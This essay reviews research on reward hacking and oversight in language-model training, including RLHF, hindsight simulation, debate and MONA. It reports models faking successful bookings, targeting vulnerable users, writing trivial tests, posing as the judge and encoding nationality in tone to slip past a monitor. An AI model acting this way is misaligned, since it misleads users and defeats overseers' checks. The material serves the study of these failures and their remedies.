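In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. In their reproduction of the experiment, the trained policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

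This changes what the reading experiment shows. If a policy has no way to tell which answer is right, it can't make its answers much more accurate, so it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer policy (Llama 3.1) and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories off again and kept the rest of the newer setup, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward increased. The cut-off stories therefore explain why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but the older policy or the lack of written reasoning may have contributed to the original decline.

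Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also have limited information. But their paper doesn't mention this choice, and a developer would normally try to give the policy enough text to answer the question. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task, the task-specific reward model or the human study. The finding that these policies misled people still stands, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a policy can often raise its reward by being right.

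Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, limits how far approval can exceed accuracy when a language model judges without reference answers. The gap is at most one minus the policy's accuracy, since no judge can approve more than 100% of answers. Persuasion can therefore add at most five points for a policy that is right 95% of the time, but up to 70 for one that is right 30% of the time. Zhou also found approval exceeding accuracy without any training, by generating several answers to coding and competition mathematics problems and keeping the judge's favourite. A large possible gap doesn't mean that a policy will learn to persuade, though. In the corrected rerun, the policy began with 49% accuracy and could have gained up to 51 points from persuasion, but it learned to answer correctly instead.

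### Training on the thumbs-up button

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They point out that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. Carroll had also co-led an experiment on this kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly trained the chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

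The experiments used four settings. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and the Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed them too.

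In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. As an invented example, ordinary users might give good advice a reward of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give good advice 0.4 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

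| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the average score by only 0.01, which a developer could easily miss. But with a vulnerable user, encouragement earns 0.5 more than good advice, and training adjusts the chatbot's behaviour in each situation separately. Sound feedback for 98% of users therefore doesn't protect the other 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the targeting chatbot and the original one.

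Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

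The experiment shows that training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of users whose feedback rewards harm, but it can't show how large such a group is, because all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues describe their advice setting as unrealistic because the simulated users always have a good experience after choosing the harmful action. The booking setting depends less on such assumptions, since it requires only that users dislike errors and can't see what the software did.

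### Asking again after the purchase

If approval is unreliable because people give it too early, one remedy is to ask later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises people on what to buy, where to eat or which online course to take. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated result of the advice before asking for a rating.

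Each task has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. A customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features that can be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot has a table of all these attributes, which the customer can't see. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes prefers the lowest price. The true utility of the customer's choice is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions qualify, at $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 0.77.

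To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as both the customer and the judge. For each task, the judge compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. With immediate feedback, it compared the conversations as soon as the customer had decided. With partial hindsight, they first told it whether the chosen item met the requirement, and with "oracle" hindsight they gave it all the relevant information.

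Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two definitions. Let $s$ be the true state of the world after the conversation, including whether the television really has 8K resolution. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind, which determines what the customer does next, and let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit to expect from there. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[\,U(s,z)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P_W}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

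The foresight value uses $b(\cdot \mid z)$, the customer's beliefs about the world after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value instead uses $P_W$, a simulator's estimate of the world made without reading the conversation. The chatbot's words affect what the customer buys in both cases. Under foresight, they also affect how good the purchase seems, so the chatbot can raise its reward by making the customer too optimistic.

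Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when the results are simulated, including by the chatbot's own model. The simulator may be wrong about the television, but lying to the customer won't change its estimate, so the lie doesn't make the purchase look any better. They tested this with Llama 2 7B in the shopping task, scoring satisfaction and utility from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
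|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback satisfied its customers almost perfectly but left them much worse off than if they had bought nothing. The smaller simulator was less accurate but still gave most of the benefit. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

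However, an inaccurate simulator can still cause harm even when the incentive to mislead is removed. Suppose the cheapest television lacks 8K resolution, so buying it is worth −1. If the simulator gives it a 30% chance of having 8K, the purchase has an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, and training correctly discourages the sale. If the simulator gives it a 60% chance, the average value is +0.2, which is better than buying nothing, so training encourages the chatbot to sell a television the customer doesn't want. A simulated result is still a judgement, and it must be accurate enough to rank the available actions correctly.

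### How long to wait

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the aftermath an evaluator needs to see. Suppose the benefit at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, with a discount factor of $\gamma$ on later steps. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps after the conversation, the difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

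The expression is the largest difference that all the unseen steps could make together. If $N is large enough, an evaluator who compares results by the Bradley–Terry formula will therefore choose almost as if they had seen everything. With benefits between 0 and 1, bringing this difference below 0.05 takes 50 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 756 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The theorem limits the worst possible error, but it doesn't guarantee that each extra step improves the verdict. An operation may look like a mistake for weeks before the patient benefits, so an evaluator who watches for ten days could judge it less accurately than one who judged it beforehand. The theorem also takes the results as given, so it doesn't cover errors in the simulator or the extra noise that luck adds as the evaluator watches for longer.

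### What 200 shoppers could and couldn't see

Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with 200 participants across ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Liang and colleagues used this choice to measure regret.

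| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight simulation (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot. People could tell the two chatbots apart only after learning what they had bought. The replies were written in advance, and people in the same scenario and group drew on the same set, so the 200 participants provide less independent evidence than they would if each had received separately written replies. But the hindsight-trained chatbot did better consistently across the scenarios.

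The design favours results over judgement because the result reveals a hidden fact and luck plays almost no part. A television's resolution is fixed before the conversation begins, so learning whether it is 8K shows whether the chatbot lied. A judge who read the conversation alongside the attribute table could catch the same lie before any purchase. The experiment has no group of chatbots trained by such a judge, so it can't show whether using results works better than giving the judge the facts. If one in ten good televisions broke in the first week, hindsight ratings would penalise some honest advice, and outcome bias could make the penalty too large.

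Partial hindsight can also leave the evaluator without relevant information. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot had two suitable models, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and it did have adjustable racks, so the result gave the customer no reason to complain, despite paying $180 too much. The evaluator learned about the purchase but not the rejected options, so the chatbot could still gain by hiding them.

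None of the training feedback in these tasks came from real people. In a separate check, 30 people compared the stores in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated judge every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

### Giving the judge a critic

Another way to help the judge is to point out flaws before it decides. In debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward by convincing it. If exposing a mistake is easier than hiding one, a weak judge should be able to supervise stronger models.

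Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Without debate, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. With debate, the same policy also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of the solution before the vote. If the solution earned $r$, the critic earned $1-r$. A further run rewarded answers that matched the answer key, which the other runs used only for measurement.

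| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so even without help it trained a policy that outperformed it. But with the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, as though they had already approved its answer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. This matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

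Kenton and colleagues ran the judge-only version three times, debate four times and the answer-key version once. They acknowledge that they overstate the statistical certainty of the two-point difference by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate let the policy mislead the judge in a new way, through the critic. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the critic learned to write long ones and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely did, because objecting brought more reward.

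Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic became less honest, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem. When the policy could answer the critique, accuracy rose almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge, although the policy also began to write in capital letters and make accusations.

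They also trained the critic with the answer key, to find out what was limiting debate. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. It had therefore learned things that would have helped the judge, and the difficulty was getting the judge to accept them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a related limit in debates without training. A critic helps only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has read just the opening argument.

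The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF, than when it gave a verdict on one. Kenton and colleagues also found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more fully than gains from the answer key. They suggest this is because tricks that work on a judge tend to work on any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

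### Letting a later judge set the reward

A critic can report only what some current model can detect. Developers could instead keep a record of the policy's work and let a better-equipped judge set the reward months or years later. Chess programs today can grade a move from a 1960 championship more reliably than any grandmaster could at the time. Similarly, a later judge of an AI system's work might find an error in an old proof or identify the original that a picture was copied from.

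This reward would still be based on judgement, so it needn't depend on luck. The old work also has an advantage as evidence because the policy optimized it for the judge at the time and can't revise it to suit a later one.

In practice, developers would train on the best judgement available now and save the prompt, the answer and everything the policy read or did. Later, they would regrade a random sample and train on the corrected rewards. By then the policy will have changed, and the usual correction multiplies each old example's contribution by

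$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid h)}$$

which is how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce the same answer. For long answers, this number becomes unmanageable. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely than before, $w$ is about 21,000. If it makes each one 1% less likely, $w$ is about 1/23,000. A few old answers would then dominate the update and most would hardly count.

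Developers could avoid this by training a reward model to predict the later judge's verdicts and using its predictions straight away. But the policy could then learn to fool the reward model, and nobody would find out until the next round of regrading.

A reward that arrives five years late can't improve the advice people receive in the meantime, and it may end up training a successor that makes different mistakes. Announcing that a better judge will regrade the advice later doesn't solve this, because ordinary training changes a policy only through rewards it has already applied. The announcement could affect behaviour now only if the policy had already learned to act on such promises.

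A later judge also needs the right records. Any competent judge could catch the booking chatbot's lie years afterwards if the developers kept the log of the failed booking, but without the log even a much better judge might be unable to tell. The judge would also have to set aside what people learned in the meantime. A health assistant that followed the best evidence of 2026 gave good advice, even if a trial in 2030 overturns that evidence. And if the later judge is derived from the policy it is grading, it may share the same blind spots.

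The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues contains a small version of the idea. The "correct" answers in QuALITY are judgements made by three to five people who had no time limit, so the policy trained on correctness was in effect trained on those people's judgements. The judgements were made before training began, which avoided the delay. But Wen and colleagues consider such careful evaluation too expensive for large-scale training.

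## Training experiments in which the overseer never sees the result

Liang and colleagues made their chatbots more honest by showing the evaluator what happened after the advice. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend nearly the opposite for agents that work through long tasks. They propose scoring each action on how useful it looks for the future, and never changing that score because of what happens later.

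The worry behind these experiments is that an agent can manipulate the result it is rewarded for. In a hypothetical example, a company trains an agent to run its customer support and bases the reward on a satisfaction survey at the end of the month. In the first week, the agent tidies the mailing list, and customers with unresolved complaints drop off it. The survey results are excellent. Training on them rewards the tidying that helped produce them, so the agent can learn the trick without anyone noticing. An overseer who scored the tidying in the first week, before the survey, would have had no particular reason to rate it highly, even if they missed the trick completely.

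Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high total reward by following a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and the strategy needs at least two steps that would not have been enough separately. They consider it more dangerous than a hack within a single step, such as flattering a user, because early steps can tamper with how the overseer evaluates later ones, or lead into situations no person has experience with.

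Training against a monitor can make a harmful strategy harder to catch. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending emails containing malicious code. If training penalizes the agent whenever a scanner detects the code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under their method, compression brings no extra reward unless the overseer has reason to think compressed code is better.

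### Two sources of foresight

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step $t$ favours the action with the highest

$$r_t + E[\,\gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\,]$$

so an early action gets credit for everything that follows from it. MONA removes all the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

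Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action. The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is what the step itself earns, often zero until the task is finished. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

To train a language model this way, the program first lets the agent work through the whole task as usual. It then splits the record into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and treats each step as a complete task, so that later steps cannot change the reward for earlier ones.

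In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". An agent gets the first kind by learning which early actions tend to lead to reward later, whether or not anybody understands why. It gets the second kind from an overseer who thinks ahead when scoring its actions. The MONA method keeps only the second kind, so training encourages a long plan only if each step made sense to the overseer at the time.

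The agent can still become very good at long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next situation under the best possible play, an agent trained perfectly on this objective will play as well as possible. If the approval is instead the value an expert could expect by finishing the task personally, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it improves on the expert's next action wherever a better one exists. Training never adds up the approvals, so they can be values without causing the confusion of reward with value that left one agent at the top of a ladder.

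They also prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate situation, its instantaneous reward and the overseer's approval, but nothing later. The incentive to influence approval includes an incentive to mislead the overseer about where the action will lead.

MONA still allows some checks on results. In the two language-model experiments, the reward for the agent's last step came from running its code or comparing its decision with a label. MONA didn't use that reward to train the step before it.

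### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, an agent has some influence over how the overseer will measure its work. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten test cases for it. It then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long code. Another model scores the tests, giving full marks to a test with a valid input and the correct output. The scoring instructions include no criterion for whether the tests cover the whole problem.

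The program's reward counts ten times as much as the score for the tests. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests score 1 and the agent's program passes 80% of them, while easy tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. The thorough tests give a total reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and the easy ones give 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 = 1.09, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, only the tests' weighted score counts at the first step, which favours the thorough tests by 0.1 to 0.09.

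Farquhar and colleagues trained ten ordinary agents and ten MONA agents on the same step-by-step scores. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents' programs did better on high-quality tests that neither method used for training.

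In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA should produce good tests when easy ones can also be correct. Lindner replied that if the scoring model had rewarded only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have scored the same, and training would have left the agent's initial habits unchanged. He suspects that the scoring model also gave thorough tests higher scores, although nobody had told it to, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

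The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests. The good tests came from something else, probably a mix of the agent's existing habits and the scoring model's preferences. Filan pointed out that easy tests are also the shortest and simplest to write, so another agent might start with worse habits. Lindner replied that a human overseer would resemble the scoring model, in that people find ten identical tests odd even if they can't say what is wrong with them.

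### Nationality in the tone of a summary

In the second experiment, the final reward favours something the designers don't want. An agent has to accept or reject an application for a $5,000 loan without considering the applicant's nationality. It first summarizes the application, and a monitoring model penalizes any reference to nationality, including indirect hints. The agent then decides from the summary alone, earning +1 if its decision matches the correct label and −1 if it doesn't.

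Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the label, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. An agent that uses income and expenses can therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

Agents from both training methods almost never triggered the monitor, and their average penalties were below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. The MONA agents scored about as well as they could without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored close to the maximum, which is possible only if their summaries conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores didn't change. These results held across five training runs of each method.

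The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one application, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, and the right label was "accept", the agent's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Either summary would read as a reasonable opinion about a tight budget.

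The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still avoided mentioning it and encoded it in the tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before training. The MONA agent behaved well mainly because its summaries received no reward from the decision that followed. An overseer who wanted the summaries to be useful as well as neutral would have had to judge their usefulness separately.

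### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent earns 1 point for every box, less 0.01 for each move. It can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view and then getting two boxes into the hole.

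Suppose the honest route takes 8 moves and the dishonest one 20 (these numbers are also invented). The totals are 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an agent that plans to the end will block the camera. For MONA, the researchers computed approval from a policy that scores once and stops. An agent 8 moves from the hole gets a combined reward of 0.92 for a step towards it. A step away leaves the agent 9 moves from the hole and earns 0.90. Each step of the detour towards the camera therefore earns 0.02 less than a step towards the hole, and the calculation never includes the second point.

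The MONA agent learned to push in one box. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA stopped the blocking in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval and allowed training to look further ahead than one step. Good forecasts and short horizons worked best. With worse forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, which is unsurprising when the forecasts for two moves differ by 0.02 and the errors have a standard deviation of up to 0.9. With a long enough horizon, the agent began to block the camera. Even with large errors, at least one horizon was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. The range of safe horizons was wider in a version where the agent needed three boxes to block the camera.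 A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't know that range in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

The approval in this experiment came from a program already written to treat a second box as undesirable. The experiment shows what happens when an overseer's forecasts are right, or right apart from random error, but not how to obtain such forecasts for a harder task.

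### When results come back in

Developers often calculate rewards for individual steps from final results. They might have a model finish the task many times from a given step and use the share of successes as that step's reward. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, and the critic in actor-critic methods does something similar, but MONA rules out both as sources of approval. If easy tests lead to a passing program 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time, the easy tests get a reward of 0.95 and the thorough tests 0.60. The agent can then learn the hack one step at a time, because the reward includes the foresight that MONA was supposed to remove.

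On the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent was still training only on the immediate reward, and the frozen model wasn't learning, so the two could not develop a code together. But nationality began to affect the decisions again, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model towards the decision that nationality predicted.

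They arrange the possible kinds of approval on a scale, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The overseer must be able to complete the whole plan |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching | The overseer must see why the action helps |
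| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or research team | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will succeed and count it in the action's favour |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Much like ordinary training, except that hacks must work in the simulator |
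| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Identical to ordinary training |

The programming and loan experiments used the second kind of approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced.

The third row shows that a more accurate forecast of the measured reward can lead the overseer to reward a hack. Traders betting on the loan agent's reward might notice the coded tone, work out that the decision will match the label, and bid the price up. Their forecast of the measured reward would be correct, but the overseer needs a forecast of how good the decision will be.

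Under this rule, the overseer can't consider what followed from this agent's action but may use other evidence. For example, a doctor scoring the health assistant can use published studies of how often chest tightness turns out to be a heart attack. Farquhar and colleagues would also allow an overseer to spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences of one action before approving it.

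### A learned overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested the camera game with approval from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. Heath trained two simple classifiers on samples of play. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

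| Training | Blocked the camera | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team released with its code, so they confirm the original findings without repeating the runs. The last row comes from Heath's own run of 1,536 training steps, part of a set of experiments that used between 768 and 3,072 steps. The original runs used about a million.

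If each training step is one move in the grid, as is usual, 1,536 steps amount to about 31 games of maximum length. An agent with so little practice fails at nearly everything, and the hack, blocking the camera before scoring twice, is harder than scoring once. We would therefore expect no hacking, whatever the agent's reward. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any consistent behaviour. Most settings were also run only once.

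With a longer run, the agent might have learned the intended behaviour, or it might have found moves that the classifiers rated too highly. Heath's experiment doesn't show which would have happened, and that is what matters for a learned overseer. The classifiers also needed labelled examples of the hack, whereas the main attraction of MONA is that it should work when nobody has identified the hack.

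### Held to what the overseer can foresee

An agent rewarded for what its overseer can foresee won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Christiano also grants that some actions work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent whose overseer approves only of actions it understands may never take them. Making the overseer smarter may not solve this, because a smarter agent will find further actions that are even harder to explain.

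In a 2020 debate with Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that looking at results is much easier than predicting them. If an agent sends an email, an overseer using approval has to decide at once whether it was a good email, whereas an overseer using ordinary rewards can give it zero, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then. Training will pass the credit back to the email. For a complicated strategy, Ngo expected the overseer to set the approval by imagining the consequences and judging how good they were, in which case the overseer might as well wait and look at the real ones.

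Ngo also doubted that approval was any safer. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, let $s'$ be the situation that follows, and define an ordinary reward as

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

When an agent adds up these rewards over a task, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the approval at the next step if the agent takes the most approved action there. The highest total it can get from any action onward is therefore that action's approval. An agent that plans to the end of the task learns the same behaviour as one that looks only at the next step, so the approvals and the rewards carry the same dangers. For example, if an overseer approves of whatever will lead to more berries, and gaining power would lead to more berries, the overseer will approve of gaining power.

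Shah agreed that reward and approval are equivalent when the feedback is perfect, but thought that people make different mistakes with each. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy score highest, which a small error in approval usually can't do. When training adds up the rewards, an agent can collect the same mistaken reward over and over, as in the loops that Knox and colleagues studied. In Shah's example, a boat-racing agent went round in circles for points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. In the berry example, an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop.

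Like Christiano, Shah pointed out that somebody has to predict effects that are too far off to wait for. If the agent makes the predictions, people have to trust that it is choosing what they would call good.

Shah suggested that an overseer could watch the whole task and then approve or disapprove each step. Ngo answered that if a series of actions misled the overseer into thinking the final state was wonderful, the overseer would approve of every action that led there. Approval would then reward the same hack that ordinary training would. Shah agreed that the overseer shouldn't wait long enough for that to happen, and the 2025 paper forbids approval based on observed results.

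The remaining disagreement was about the overseer. Shah accepted that someone training an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to judge by consequences, but expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent. In debate, for example, the overseer is in effect the judge and the critic together, so their combined ability sets the limit on the agent's. The agent can be faster and cheaper than the pair without exceeding that limit.

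The ceiling can also be higher than what the overseer could do unaided, since the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment trained a policy that outperformed it. But that judge read finished solutions. Predicting the result of one step in a long project is harder, and Ngo's objection is strongest there. The objection is weaker when the result is slow to arrive or noisy, or when the agent can influence how the overseer measures it, because the overseer then gains less by waiting for the result.

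### What a single step can still do

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test input and returned the matching output, which passes every test without solving the problem. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this. Lindner argues that single-step hacks are easier to find and fix than multi-step ones, because an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step. Flattery and false claims about a medication list are also single-step hacks, so the evidence that policies learn to mislead evaluators applies fully to MONA.

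One of Ngo's examples, as Filan retells it, also concerns a single step. An agent is writing a book, and the overseer reads its first paragraph and imagines the rest. The imagined book would sell well, but it is propaganda, and the overseer either doesn't notice or has been won over. This forecast misleads the overseer into rewarding the first step of a long plan that nobody should want.

Many mistakes by an overseer will be less serious. In a reply to a question below the blog post, Shah described an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve when the agent clicks "Menu" instead of "Book". At the next step, the overseer can see that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent will waste some clicks but should still get the table. Shah would even let the overseer see the page that loads after each click, since the immediate result of one step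 gives an agent little room to set anything up.

Short-sighted training also doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. Ngo and Shah agreed that an agent may have to reason about distant consequences to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might have goals of its own and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. Training wouldn't reward this, but might not prevent it. An agent could also stumble into a hack. In the camera game, an agent that found the camera already blocked and a second box at the edge of the hole would still earn a point for pushing that box in.

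In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems were weak enough for people to catch and correct most hacks. They intended it for agents whose mistakes people can no longer detect. Developers would then have to choose steps small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

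## Training experiments with answer keys in mathematics and code

Farquhar and colleagues kept results out of training because an agent working through a long task can tamper with them. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, that answer is fixed before the policy starts, and a program can quickly check the policy's reply against it. Luck doesn't affect the result after the policy replies, so an informed judge has little noise to remove. Researchers can train one copy of a policy on a judge's assessments and another on the answer key, then compare them. They still have to decide whether they want only the right answer or also an argument that establishes it.

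### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared these two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. One model learned from its own attempts that had reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when annotators read solutions with right answers, they found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

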